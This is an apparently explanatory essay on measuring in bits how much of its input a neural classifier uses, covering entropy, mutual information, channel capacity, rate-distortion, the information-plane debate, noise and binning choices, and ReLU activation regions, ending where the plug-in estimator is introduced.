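# Measuring how much of its input a classifier uses, in bits, and whether channel capacity can index interpretability

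## What it means for a classifier to use information from its input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most image classifiers are neural networks that pass the image through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers that the network computes from the layer before, and the last layer holds one score per category. The network predicts the category with the highest score. The layers between the image and the last layer are called hidden layers, and their numbers are called activations.

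An image usually holds far more detail than the prediction depends on. A network that labels a photograph "school bus" may have relied on the shape of the vehicle, the road beneath it or only a patch of yellow in one corner, and researchers want to measure how much of the image it used. Information theory provides a way to measure this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The theory began with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper on how fast telegraph and telephone lines can carry messages. A classifier resembles a telegraph line in that an image goes in and a label comes out, and one can calculate how many bits got through.

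A network that uses few bits of its input might be easier to understand, since less information passing through could mean less to explain. The bit count would then be an interpretability index, a single number that ranks models by how well people can understand or predict them. But "how many bits" has several meanings for a classifier, with different formulas and often very different values.

In a toy example, the input is eight fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s. Classifier A outputs the first flip and ignores the rest. Classifier B outputs the parity of all eight, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. Throughout, X stands for the input, T for the activations of a hidden layer, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the predicted label. All four are random variables because their values depend on which input is drawn.

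### Entropy, and the size of an image

The entropy of a random variable is the average number of bits it takes to identify its value. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible values. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, a graduate textbook, explain the formula with the game of twenty questions. Suppose X is a, b, c or d, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A good player asks "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?", and so needs one question half the time, two questions a quarter of the time and three otherwise. That averages 1.75 questions, and the formula gives 1.75 bits. The match is not always exact, but the best strategy never averages fewer questions than the entropy, or more than one question above it.

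Shannon proved that, up to the choice of unit, this formula is the only one that meets three requirements: it changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and gives the same total when a choice is split into two successive ones. However, he wrote that the real justification for the definition lies in what follows from it.

Entropy is largest when all values are equally likely, and then it equals the logarithm of the number of values. Eight fair flips have 256 equally likely outcomes, so H(X) = log₂ 256 = 8 bits. Classifiers A and B both output 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so H(Ŷ) is 1 bit for each.

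A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three colour values per pixel. At 8 bits per value, it takes up 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits of storage. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, and only if the classifier gives all 1,000 labels equally often. The image therefore takes up about 121,000 bits of storage for every bit the label could convey.

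The storage figure is an upper bound on the entropy. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and some combinations of pixel values almost never occur, so photographs can be compressed. How far the entropy falls below 1.2 million bits depends on which images one expects, because entropy in this sense is a property of the distribution of inputs, not of a single image.

People also discard most of the information that reaches them. McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton (2018), in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience*, compare the roughly 10,000,000 bits that a digital camera uses for one photograph with an estimate that humans learn about two bits per second. Classification consists of discarding information, so discarding most of an image is not a flaw in a classifier. The open question is how much of the image influenced the classification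 before being discarded.

### Mutual information

Entropy describes one variable at a time. To connect the input with a layer or a label takes a second step. Write H(X|T) for the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once T is known. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t))].

The expression on the right compares how often x and t occur together with how often they would if they were independent. It is zero exactly when they are independent.

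McDonnell and colleagues use the roll of a die as an example. Let X be the number on the die and let T record only whether it is even or odd. Before anyone learns T there are six possibilities, or log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards there are three, or 1.585 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit. (The printed answer in the review is log₂ 3, which is a slip: that is the uncertainty left over, and the mutual information is the part that went away.)

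Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty, and a single observation can increase uncertainty instead. Polyanskiy and Wu take two fair flips and let X be 1 if at least one of them is 1. The entropy of X is about 0.81 bits, because X is 1 three times out of four. If the second flip is 0, X depends entirely on the first, and the uncertainty rises to a full bit. If the second flip is 1, the uncertainty falls to zero, so the average remaining uncertainty is half a bit. A classifier's mutual information therefore does not measure how much any particular image contributed to its own label.

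The definition is symmetric, so one can equally write I(X;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X). This form has a useful consequence and a slightly deflating one. A trained classifier normally gives the same label every time it receives the same image, which makes H(Ŷ|X) zero, and then

I(X;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ).

Anyone can compute this by counting how often each label comes out, without looking at the images, so the number doesn't measure accuracy. If a network spread its 1,000 labels evenly over the images by some nonsensical rule, its labels would carry 9.97 bits about the input, the same as those of a perfect classifier on a balanced collection.

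Replacing the image with its true label makes the measure depend on accuracy. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a network that recognises handwritten digits as a communication channel, but their input variable has ten states, one per digit, and they compute its entropy from the labels rather than from all possible images. In the notation used here, they measure I(Y;Ŷ), which cannot exceed log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. This value is low before training, when the network's weights are random and its outputs have little to do with the digit shown, and reaches its maximum when the network classifies every digit correctly.

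Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one renaming of the values, so even I(Y;Ŷ) does not quite measure accuracy. A classifier that called every 3 a 4, every 4 a 5, and so on, with every 9 called a 0, would get every digit wrong but have the same I(Y;Ŷ) as a perfect classifier. I(X;Ŷ) and I(Y;Ŷ) are both called the information between input and output, but they are different quantities.

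### What processing can do to information

Between image and label lie the hidden layers, and the main theorem about them is the data processing inequality: processing a variable cannot add information about its source. If the prediction depends on the input only through the activations T, then

I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;T).

A layer that retains 4 bits about the input, for example, cannot feed a later layer that has 5. The proof takes two lines. Write the information that T and Ŷ jointly give about X in both orders:

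I(X;T,Ŷ) = I(X;T) + I(X;Ŷ|T) = I(X;Ŷ) + I(X;T|Ŷ).

Here I(X;Ŷ|T) is the information that Ŷ adds about X once T is known. It is zero because Ŷ depends on X only through T. The last term, I(X;T|Ŷ), cannot be negative, so I(X;T) is at least as large as I(X;Ŷ).

This condition matters in practice because many modern networks have connections that skip layers. In such a network, T has to include everything that passes from the earlier part to the later part at that depth. If T leaves out what a skip connection carries, the inequality may not hold.

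Three-layer versions of the two coin-flip classifiers illustrate the theorem. The first layer of classifier A keeps flips one to four, the second keeps flips one and two, and the third keeps flip one. The first layer of classifier B computes four parities, those of flips one and two, three and four, five and six, and seven and eight. Its second layer combines the four parities into two, and its third combines the two into one. In both networks the layers retain 4, 2 and 1 bits about the input, so the information profiles are identical even though A copies one flip and B combines all eight.

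The inequality also holds for the true label, so I(Y;Ŷ) cannot exceed I(Y;X), the information the image contains about its label. A deeper network therefore cannot create information about the category. Its layers can rearrange the existing information until a simple final step can pick out the answer, but mutual information does not measure this kind of progress.

### Capacity, and how noise sets it

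The mutual information between a classifier's input and output depends on the probabilities of the inputs, so it can change even when the classifier doesn't. Suppose each coin shows 1 only a tenth of the time. The output of classifier A then has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The parity of eight such coins is odd 41.6% of the time, so the output of classifier B has an entropy of 0.98 bits. B now transmits about twice as much information as A.

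Channel capacity removes the dependence on the inputs by taking the best case. A channel is any rule that gives the probability of each output for each input, and its capacity is

C = max I(X;T), over all allowed distributions of X.

Coin-flip classifiers A and B each have a capacity of 1 bit, however biased the coins are in daily use, because each has two possible outputs and a suitable choice of inputs makes them equally likely. Shannon gives the example of a teletype that sends 32 different symbols. Its capacity is five bits per symbol, but Shannon notes that whether it reaches that rate depends on the source feeding it.

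The standard example of a noisy channel is the binary symmetric channel, which carries a 0 or a 1 and flips it with probability q. Its capacity is 1 − h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands on 1 with probability q. When q is 0.1, the capacity is 0.531 bits. The capacity C is so named because, by Shannon's coding theorem, it is the limit on reliable communication. A sender can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below C by encoding a long message over many uses of the channel, but no scheme can do this at a rate above C.

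That theorem assumes a sender who chooses the inputs. A classifier has no such sender, since nobody selects or arranges the photographs to get messages through the network. Capacity is therefore only an upper limit on how much information the classifier's ordinary inputs could convey, and they may convey far less.

Activations are usually numbers on a continuous scale, and for these the most useful result is the formula for the Gaussian channel. Take a signal, add random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and limit the average power of the signal, which for a signal centred on zero is its variance. If the signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, the capacity per use is

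C = ½ log₂ (1 + signal-to-noise ratio).

A signal-to-noise ratio of 3 gives a capacity of 1 bit, a ratio of 15 gives 2 bits, and a ratio of 1,023 gives 5. Once the ratio is large, each further bit requires about four times as much signal power. Only a Gaussian signal reaches the capacity for a given power. Polyanskiy and Wu also show that Gaussian noise gives the lowest capacity of any noise with the same variance, so the formula gives a lower bound when the noise has another distribution.

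The formula needs the limit on power because a sender could otherwise overcome any amount of noise by using larger numbers. As the noise shrinks to zero, the capacity grows without bound, which is why a noiseless layer with continuous activations can have infinite mutual information with its input. Capacity also depends on which inputs are allowed. If the signal may only be +1 or −1, it can carry at most 1 bit, however little noise there is. At low signal-to-noise ratios, though, Polyanskiy and Wu find that this restriction barely reduces capacity.

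If each activation in a layer has independent noise and its own power limit, the layer's capacity is the sum of the activations' capacities. A layer of 512 activations, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, could carry 1,024 bits. But if the network chooses among 1,000 categories, its output label can carry at most 9.97 bits.

### The fewest bits that will do

Capacity is a maximum. The rate-distortion function is a minimum, the fewest bits per input that keep a chosen error at or below a chosen level. One first picks a distortion measure d(x, x̂), a penalty for receiving the description x̂ when the truth is x, and a tolerance D. Then

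R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ with average distortion at most D.

For a single fair coin flip, if the receiver may be wrong a tenth of the time, R(0.1) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits. This matches the number for the binary symmetric channel because the shortest description that is wrong a tenth of the time behaves just like a channel that reverses one flip in ten.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, explain that computing capacity means fixing the channel and looking for the source that gets the most information through it, while computing the rate-distortion function means fixing the source and looking for the channel. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute both. They study programs that learn by trial and error. In a complicated environment, finding the best action may take too many bits, and a program that settles for a nearly best action can manage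 with fewer. The number of bits required, R(D), never rises as the tolerance for error, D, grows.

The number of bits needed depends on the choice of distortion. If the penalty counts wrongly reported coins, a perfect description of the eight flips takes 8 bits, and a description that gets a tenth of them wrong takes about 4.2. If the penalty counts wrong predictions, 1 bit is enough, since the sender can work out the classifier's output and send that. The gap is far wider for images. A description detailed enough to rebuild the photograph may need hundreds of thousands of bits, while one that only has to preserve the label, out of 1,000 possible labels, never needs more than 9.97.

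### Four questions about one classifier

"How much of its input does a classifier use?" can mean any of four things, each with its own quantity. The table gives the values for the three-layer versions of the two coin-flip classifiers, with fair coins.

| What one wants to know | Quantity | Classifier A (first flip) | Classifier B (parity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the prediction reveals about the input | Mutual information I(X;Ŷ) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
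| How much a hidden layer retains | Mutual information I(X;T) | 4, 2, 1 bits | 4, 2, 1 bits |
| How much could pass at most | Capacity from input to prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| How little would suffice for the same prediction | Rate-distortion function, with wrong predictions as the distortion and none tolerated | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For a deterministic classifier, the fewest bits that suffice are at most the information the prediction reveals about the input, because the prediction is one description that suffices. The two are equal when no errors are tolerated. By the data processing inequality, the prediction reveals no more about the input than a hidden layer retains. The information the layer retains is at most the capacity from the input to that layer, because capacity is the maximum over input distributions.

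The order explains why reports on similar networks can differ by a factor of a hundred without contradicting each other, because one may give the bits in the label and another the capacity of a wide layer with a little noise. We can also infer little about the quantity at one end of the order from the quantity at the other. For example, the layer with 512 activations has a capacity of 1,024 bits, but it could retain 1,000 bits about the photograph or only 10.

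### Transmitting a bit and reading a coin

The two classifiers match in all four rows of the table, but they use their input very differently. Classifier A reads one flip and would work just as well with the other seven coins covered. Classifier B reads all eight, in the sense that turning over any one coin always changes its output. With one coin covered, the parity of the other seven predicts the output no better than a guess.

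Measuring each coin's information about the output separately and adding the results gives the right total for classifier A but not for classifier B. In A, the first flip has 1 bit of information about the output and the others have none. In B, the parity of all eight coins is odd half the time whatever the first coin shows, so I(X₁;Ŷ) = 0. The same is true of every other coin, so the sum is 0 instead of 1 bit. Even any seven coins together have no information about the output. Polyanskiy and Wu give the two-coin version as a warning about conditional information. One coin alone has no information about whether the two differ, but it has 1 bit once the other is known.

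Adding the coins one at a time does not help either. The information in all eight is the information in the first, plus what the second adds once the first is known, and so on to the last. For classifier B, the first seven terms are zero and the last is one bit, so whichever coin comes last gets credit for the whole bit. Since the coins are interchangeable, a method that assigns credit for the bit needs a convention for sharing it.

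The number of bits a classifier transmits is therefore not the same as how much of the input it reads. Mutual information measures how much knowing the output narrows down the possible inputs. For both classifiers, the output narrows 256 possible sequences to 128. Classifier A's remaining sequences all share the same first flip, while classifier B's are spread so that the output reveals nothing about any single flip or group of seven. Mutual information is the same for both because it depends on how many sequences remain, not on how they are arranged.

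Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telephone company has to carry whichever message its customers choose. For the engineer, it matters only that the message is selected from a set. McDonnell and colleagues add that putting numbers into the formulas for entropy or capacity is not enough to make the results meaningful, because these quantities were named for their role in answering particular questions about compression and transmission. Someone who sees the classifier's output learns one bit about the coins, but that figure doesn't measure how many coins the classifier had to look at. It matches that number for A only by coincidence, and it is wrong for B.

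The figure of 1 bit for classifier B assumes a sender who has seen all eight coins and can compute their parity before sending anything. If the sender may only pass on the values of individual coins, classifier A still needs one coin and classifier B needs all eight. This count is a valid measurement and comes closer to how much of the input each classifier reads, but it is no longer the rate-distortion function, which allows every possible description.

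Inside a network, a component can also carry information about the answer without being necessary for it. Suppose a hidden layer holds two copies of the first flip. Each copy has 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the output, but removing either one alone does not change the output. Hintze and Adami point out that this kind of redundancy makes it hard to find the working parts of a network by knocking out neurons one at a time. They also describe the reverse case, in which a neuron without information or function disturbs the output when an experimenter feeds noise into it. So "used" can mean that the information is present or that the prediction would change without it, and an experiment that tests one does not establish the other.

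Noise separates the two coin-flip classifiers. Suppose each coin has a one in ten chance of turning over on its way into the classifier. Classifier A then gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, and its output has 0.531 bits about the original flips. Classifier B gives the wrong answer whenever an odd number of coins turn over, which happens with probability (1 − 0.8⁸)/2, or 41.6%, and its output has only 0.02 bits about the original flips. The capacity of each classifier falls to the same figure as the information in its output. B reads eight times as many coins as A but transmits about a twenty-sixth of the information, so the bit count now depends on how many coins a classifier reads, but in the opposite direction from what one might expect.

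## Defining a finite amount of information in a hidden layer

The layers of the two coin-flip classifiers retained 4, 2 and 1 bits because their activations could only be 0 or 1. In most neural networks activations are continuous, and the information a layer retains about its input, I(X;T), is then often infinite. To get a finite number, researchers have to limit how precisely the activations can be read, and the result depends heavily on the limit they choose.

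### Why the information is often infinite

Suppose the input is a single number X, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the layer is a single activation T = 2X. Someone who knows T can tell which half of the interval X lies in (1 bit), which of 1,024 equal slices (10 bits), or which of a million (about 20 bits). The slices can be made arbitrarily thin, so I(X;T) is infinite.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T) is also infinite at every hidden layer of an ordinary deterministic network, for almost every choice of weights. Their theorem assumes that the input distribution is at least partly continuous and that the activation function (the function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs) never becomes completely flat. Tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1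 to 1, meets the second condition, as does the leaky ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The width of the layer makes no difference, because even one activation can hold information in endless decimal places.

The ordinary ReLU is an exception. It replaces every negative number with zero, so it can send a whole range of inputs to the same value, and the information may therefore be finite for some weights.

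Digital images are discrete and finite in number, so the information is finite, but it is hardly more useful than in the continuous case. A tanh layer almost always gives different activations to different inputs, so its activations identify the input and I(X;T) = H(X). For 10,000 different, equally likely images, this is log₂ 10,000 = 13.29 bits at every layer, before and after training. The value changes only if two images start or stop sharing exactly the same activations.

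### What binning measures

Many studies got around the problem by rounding. They divided the range of each activation into intervals, called bins, and recorded only which bin it fell in. In a deterministic network the input fixes the bins, so

I(X;Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T)).

Suppose four equally likely inputs produce activations of 0.115, 0.125, 0.135 and 0.915. Each activation identifies its input, so I(X;T) is 2 bits. With bins 0.01 wide, every input has its own bin and the binned figure is also 2 bits. With bins 0.1 wide, the first three inputs share a bin and the binned figure drops to 0.81 bits. If training then moved those three activations to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65, the binned figure would return to 2 bits, although I(X;T) would not have changed. The binned figure therefore measures how tightly the activations cluster relative to the bin width.

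### The information-plane dispute

This came to light during a dispute about how neural networks learn. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed plotting each layer as a point on the "information plane", with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y), the layer's information about the true label, on the other. They suggested that a well-trained layer should come close to the best trade-off between discarding information about the input and keeping information about the label. This trade-off, known as the information bottleneck, minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight given to information about the label.

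Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted the information plane for small tanh networks whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, and the label was binary, with its two values nearly equally common. They sorted each activation into one of 30 bins and trained 50 networks from different random starting weights.

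Training appeared to have two phases. For the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. For thousands of epochs after that, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase, which they called compression, to the randomness of the training method, which estimates each change to the weights from a small batch of examples. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches outweighed the average change, and the weights began to change mostly at random. They believed that compression was largely responsible for preventing overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. However, in networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also destroyed information about the label.

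According to Amjad and Geiger, Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the compression was an artefact of binning combined with the activation function. A tanh unit with large weights gives values close to −1 or 1 for most inputs, so many different inputs fall in the same bin. Saxe and colleagues also presented experiments in which compression and good performance on new data did not always occur together.

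Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that neither side had measured I(X;T). With 4,096 equally likely patterns and tanh units, the true value is 12 bits at every layer throughout training, and the curves converged to 12 bits when they made the bins small enough. To test whether the falling curves reflected a real effect, they trained the same kind of network with a little random noise added to every hidden unit, which makes the information finite and allows it to change.

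In the noisy tanh network the information rose and then fell, much as in 2017. Plots of the activations showed that it fell because inputs from the same class gathered in the corners of the activation space, until the noise made them hard to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues showed the same process in a single noisy tanh unit, trained to separate the input 3 from −3, −1 and 1. At first the unit's weight was zero and all four inputs produced the same activation. As the weight grew, the four activations spread out, and then the three from the same class merged again, one after another. Four distinguishable inputs would give 2 bits, and merging three of them leaves 0.81 bits, the same values as in the binning example. With more noise, the three inputs were never distinguishable, so the information only rose. Whether a network compresses during training can therefore depend on how much noise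 the experimenter adds.

The claim about overfitting has less support. When Goldfeld and colleagues trained the network with a constraint that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops the weights from growing, the compression disappeared apart from small fluctuations at the start. This network classified 98% of new patterns correctly, against 97% for the one that compressed. In the network that compressed, the error measure on new data began to grow at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. A comparison of two small networks can't settle the question, but Amjad and Geiger point to stronger evidence. Some networks are designed to be invertible, which means that they discard nothing and one can reconstruct the input from their hidden layers. Some of these networks matched the best classifiers of the time.

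Goldfeld and colleagues produced compression in a tiny leaky-ReLU network and in a network with no activation function. These results contradict the claim by Saxe and colleagues that units compress only if they level off at both ends, as tanh does. A 2018 version of the Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby paper, included in Shwartz-Ziv's thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still describes the two phases and argues that trained layers end up very close to the bottleneck bound.

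The falling curves were real, then, but they showed clustering rather than a loss of information in the deterministic networks that produced them.

### Fixed noise, and the units it is measured in

Noise makes I(X;T) finite because it limits how precisely the activations can distinguish inputs. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, distinguishes noise that is part of the network, as in the experiments of Goldfeld and colleagues, from noise that researchers add only when they measure. If the noise is part of the network, later layers receive the noisy activations and I(X;T) is a property of the network itself. If the noise is added only for measurement, I(X;T) is a property of a noisy copy of a noiseless network.

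For one unit, the calculation is short. Suppose that the unit's activation has a Gaussian distribution over the inputs, with variance σ_S², and add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_N². A Gaussian variable with variance v has a differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy, of ½ log₂(2πe v). The noisy activation has variance σ_S² + σ_N², and once the input is known only the noise is left. The information is the difference:

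I(X;T) = ½ log₂[2πe(σ_S² + σ_N²)] − ½ log₂[2πe σ_N²] = ½ log₂(1 + σ_S²/σ_N²).

This is the Gaussian channel formula again, with the signal-to-noise ratio in the brackets. If the activation has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is 100 and the unit carries 3.33 bits. Reducing the noise's standard deviation to 0.01 raises the ratio to 10,000 and the information to 6.64 bits. Every further tenfold reduction adds another 3.32 bits, so the information again goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero.

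We can keep the noise at 0.1 and make the activation ten times larger by scaling up the weights that lead into the unit, then divide the next layer's weights by ten to compensate. Without noise, the network computes exactly the same function as before. But the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 100 to 10,000, which raises the figure from 3.33 to 6.64 bits. For a layer of 512 such units with independent activations, it rises from about 1,700 bits to about 3,400. ReLU units can be rescaled in the same way, although their activations are not Gaussian and the exact figures would differ.

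If the noise exists only in the measurement, this doubling reflects the units in which the network expresses its activations, not a property of the classifier. If the noise is part of the network, the change is real, because the next layer's smaller weights shrink the noise along with the signal. A network that trains with fixed noise can therefore carry more information just by increasing its weights.

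Adapting the noise, or the bins, to the spread of the activations, as Amjad and Geiger recommend, removes the effect of rescaling. But if the noise's standard deviation is always a tenth of the unit's, every Gaussian unit carries 3.33 bits, whatever it has learned. Differences between layers can then come only from how the units depend on one another and from activations that are not Gaussian.

Accuracy does not determine the noise level either. Goldfeld and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted errors on 10,000 images. The networks made 50 errors on average without noise, 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 51 with 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and 2,200 with 0.5. Accuracy is practically the same at 0.05 and 0.1, yet halving the noise adds nearly a bit per unit when the signal-to-noise ratio is high. Goldfeld and colleagues would ideally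 choose the level that gives the best accuracy, but they sometimes used more noise because that makes the information easier to estimate from a limited sample.

### Noise that the network learns

The network can also learn how much noise to add, instead of using a fixed amount. In the variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2017, one layer computes a mean for each activation and the amount of noise to add for each image. Training penalises both wrong predictions and the information that gets through the layer. More noise lowers the information but makes the predictions worse, so training leads to an intermediate amount.

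The conditional entropy bottleneck is a variant that penalises only the information beyond the label, I(X;T|Y). Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, explain how training supplies an estimate at no extra cost. A small second network learns a reference distribution of activations for each class. The penalty is the average divergence of each image's activations from the reference for its class, where divergence is a measure, in bits, of how far one distribution is from another. It satisfies

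penalty = I(X;T|Y) + the average divergence of the true class distribution from the reference.

The last term cannot be negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on the information. The bound is close if the reference fits well.

Rescaling the activations is harmless here if the noise and the reference scale with them. But the method applies only to classifiers trained in this way, and the number of bits depends on how heavily training penalised them. A low figure is also ambiguous, because the signal-to-noise ratio falls when the activations within a class move closer together or when the noise grows. Adilova and colleagues compared about 500 models and found that low information did not reliably go with tight clusters.

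Bottleneck-trained networks often do better on new or deliberately altered images. Amjad and Geiger also think that this improvement comes at least partly from the noise and approximate penalties used in training, because these push the classes apart and exact mutual information does not.

### Continuous dropout

Dropout, which randomly switches off some activations, already adds noise to many networks during training. But ordinary dropout does not make the information finite for tanh units. It sometimes leaves the whole layer unchanged, and those cases alone make the information infinite.

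Continuous dropout multiplies each activation by a random number, typically drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on 1. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer showed in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) that this makes I(X;T) finite, with a proof that covers ReLU networks. The 2026 paper extends the result to smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid, for inputs with a bounded density on a bounded region.

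Noise proportional to an activation vanishes when the activation is zero. Near such a point the noise is so small that the information could become infinite. The proof shows that the zeros take up no volume in the space of inputs, and that the activation can't approach zero faster than some power of the distance to them. The part of the calculation that could be infinite then reduces to integrals of log(r) times a power of r, where r is the distance to the nearest zero, and these are finite.

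Multiplying the activations by ten also multiplies the noise by ten, so rescaling does not change the measured information. The measurement still depends on the variance of the random factor. It also describes the network with dropout on. Adilova and colleagues left dropout on for their measurements, but engineers normally turn it off when they use a classifier.

### Discrete activations

The last remedy is to restrict each activation to a few values. A layer of 512 on-off units can carry at most 512 bits, and with 8 bits per activation the limit is 4,096, however large the weights are. Computers already store activations with finite precision, so every layer has such a limit, but at 32 bits per activation the limit for the same layer is 16,384 bits, which is too high to be very useful.

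Even coarse rounding can leave the measured information near its maximum. When Goldfeld and colleagues reduced every activation in a network for MNIST to two values, the entropy of every layer stayed at about 13.29 bits throughout training. That is log₂ 10,000, the maximum for 10,000 images, so the binary patterns identified nearly every image. Compression was visible only in individual units. Rounding so coarsely that only the predicted label remains gives I(X;Ŷ), which is finite but no longer describes the layer.

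### Using the network's own regions

The experimenter chooses noise levels and bin widths, but a ReLU network also divides its inputs into groups without any such choice. Each unit is on when it outputs a positive number and off when it outputs zero. Inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units form a region, and within a region the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses the region as a discrete label for the input, written Π. Rescaling the activations by a positive factor leaves Π unchanged because the same units stay on.

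In a simple example, the input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the layer has two units, ReLU(x − 0.25) and ReLU(x − 0.5). Both are off below 0.25, only the first is on between 0.25 and 0.5, and both are on above 0.5. These three regions have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so H(Π) is 1.5 bits. The input determines the region, so I(X;Π) is also 1.5 bits. I(X;T) is infinite because the activations reveal x exactly whenever it is above 0.25.

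Let the true label be 1 when x is above 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Its entropy is 0.81 bits. The region determines the label except when both units are on, which happens half the time and leaves one bit of uncertainty. So I(Y;Π) is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The activations always determine the label, so I(Y;T) is 0.81 bits.

The paper's main theorem connects these quantities:

I(Y;T) = I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T|Π) − I(Y;Π|T).

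The proof expands I(Y;Π,T), the information that the region and the activations jointly give about the label, in both orders. I(Y;Π) is the "routing" information, what the region reveals about the label. I(Y;T|Π) is what the activations add once the region is known, and I(Y;Π|T) is what the region adds once the activations are known. In the example the equation reads 0.81 = 0.31 + 0.50 − 0. The last term is always zero in the first layer, where the activations show which units are on. Deeper in the network, two regions can produce the same activations, and the term is positive if their labels differ.

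In deterministic networks with continuous inputs, I(X;T) becomes infinite, but I(Y;T) can never exceed the entropy of the label, so the paper isn't quite right to describe I(Y;T) as ill-defined.

To estimate the routing information, one runs a set of test inputs through the network, counts how often each label occurs in each region, and computes the mutual information between region and label from these frequencies. This fails when there are too many regions. If every test input has a region to itself, the region identifies the input and hence its label, so the estimate equals the label entropy even for a network that has learned nothing. The method therefore checks occupancy, which is the number of regions that contain data divided by the number of test inputs and makes the estimate worthless when it is near 1.

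Occupancy rises quickly with network size. In networks with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each, occupancy was 0.12 with 7 units per layer, 0.74 with 15, 0.95 with 25 and almost 1 with 50. According to the paper, nearly every image probably has its own region in the much larger convolutional networks used for real images.

Merging similar regions helps a little. The method combines two regions if the same units in the last layer are on and the relative difference between their matrices is below a chosen tolerance. With ten or more input numbers and a tolerance of 0.5, merging lowered the estimate for networks with 15 units per layer to 0.27–0.43 bits below the label entropy of 3.32 bits. With 50 units per layer, it made almost no difference because nearly every region had its own distinct matrix. The tolerance is also the kind of arbitrary setting the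 method was meant to avoid. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 changed some estimates by as much as 0.30 bits.

Across 75 networks and three data sets, the unmerged estimates correlated at about 0.9 with estimates from binning, clustering the activations and a nearest-neighbour method. These correlations are high partly because the three data sets have different label entropies. On MNIST alone, they were between 0.69 and 0.76.

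In a control experiment, the researchers trained networks on synthetic points in seven classes, with a label entropy of 2.64 bits, but shuffled the training labels so that there was nothing to learn. The information about the true labels fell from 1.95 to 1.41 bits in a narrow network, but only from 2.54 to 2.43 bits in a wider one, although the wider network classified just 15.9% of new points correctly. Points of the same class lie close together in this data set, so almost any fine division of the space separates the classes fairly well. High information about the labels is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the classes.

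These results all concern information about the label. H(Π), computed from the same counts, is the relevant quantity for how much of its input a classifier uses. The narrow network trained on the correct labels had about 59 occupied regions, so its regions carried at most log₂ 59, or 5.9 bits, about the input, compared with 1.95 bits about the label. H(Π) needs no noise level or bin width, but it leaves out where an input lies within its region. With 10,000 test images, the estimate also cannot exceed 13.29 bits, the value for any network that puts each image in its own region.

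## Estimating mutual information from a test set

Noise or discrete activations make I(X;T) finite, but computing it exactly requires the probability of every input and every activation pattern. A researcher usually has only a test set of a few thousand images and has to estimate I(X;T) from those.

The analyst chooses an estimator that suits the size of the layer and the number of bits expected, and tests it on artificial data of similar size whose mutual information is known. The analyst then reruns it on subsets of the test set to check whether the estimate depends on the number of samples. The report should give the estimate with an interval and state whether the estimate is an upper bound, a lower bound or neither. The interval usually reflects only sampling error, not the estimator's bias, so an estimator that can't exceed 8 bits may give 7.9 ± 0.05 bits for a layer that carries 500.

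### Counting patterns

The plug-in estimator counts how often each activation pattern occurs and puts the observed frequencies into the entropy formula. If pattern t occurs n_t times among N test inputs, then

Ĥ(T) = Σ (n_t/N) log₂ (N/n_t).

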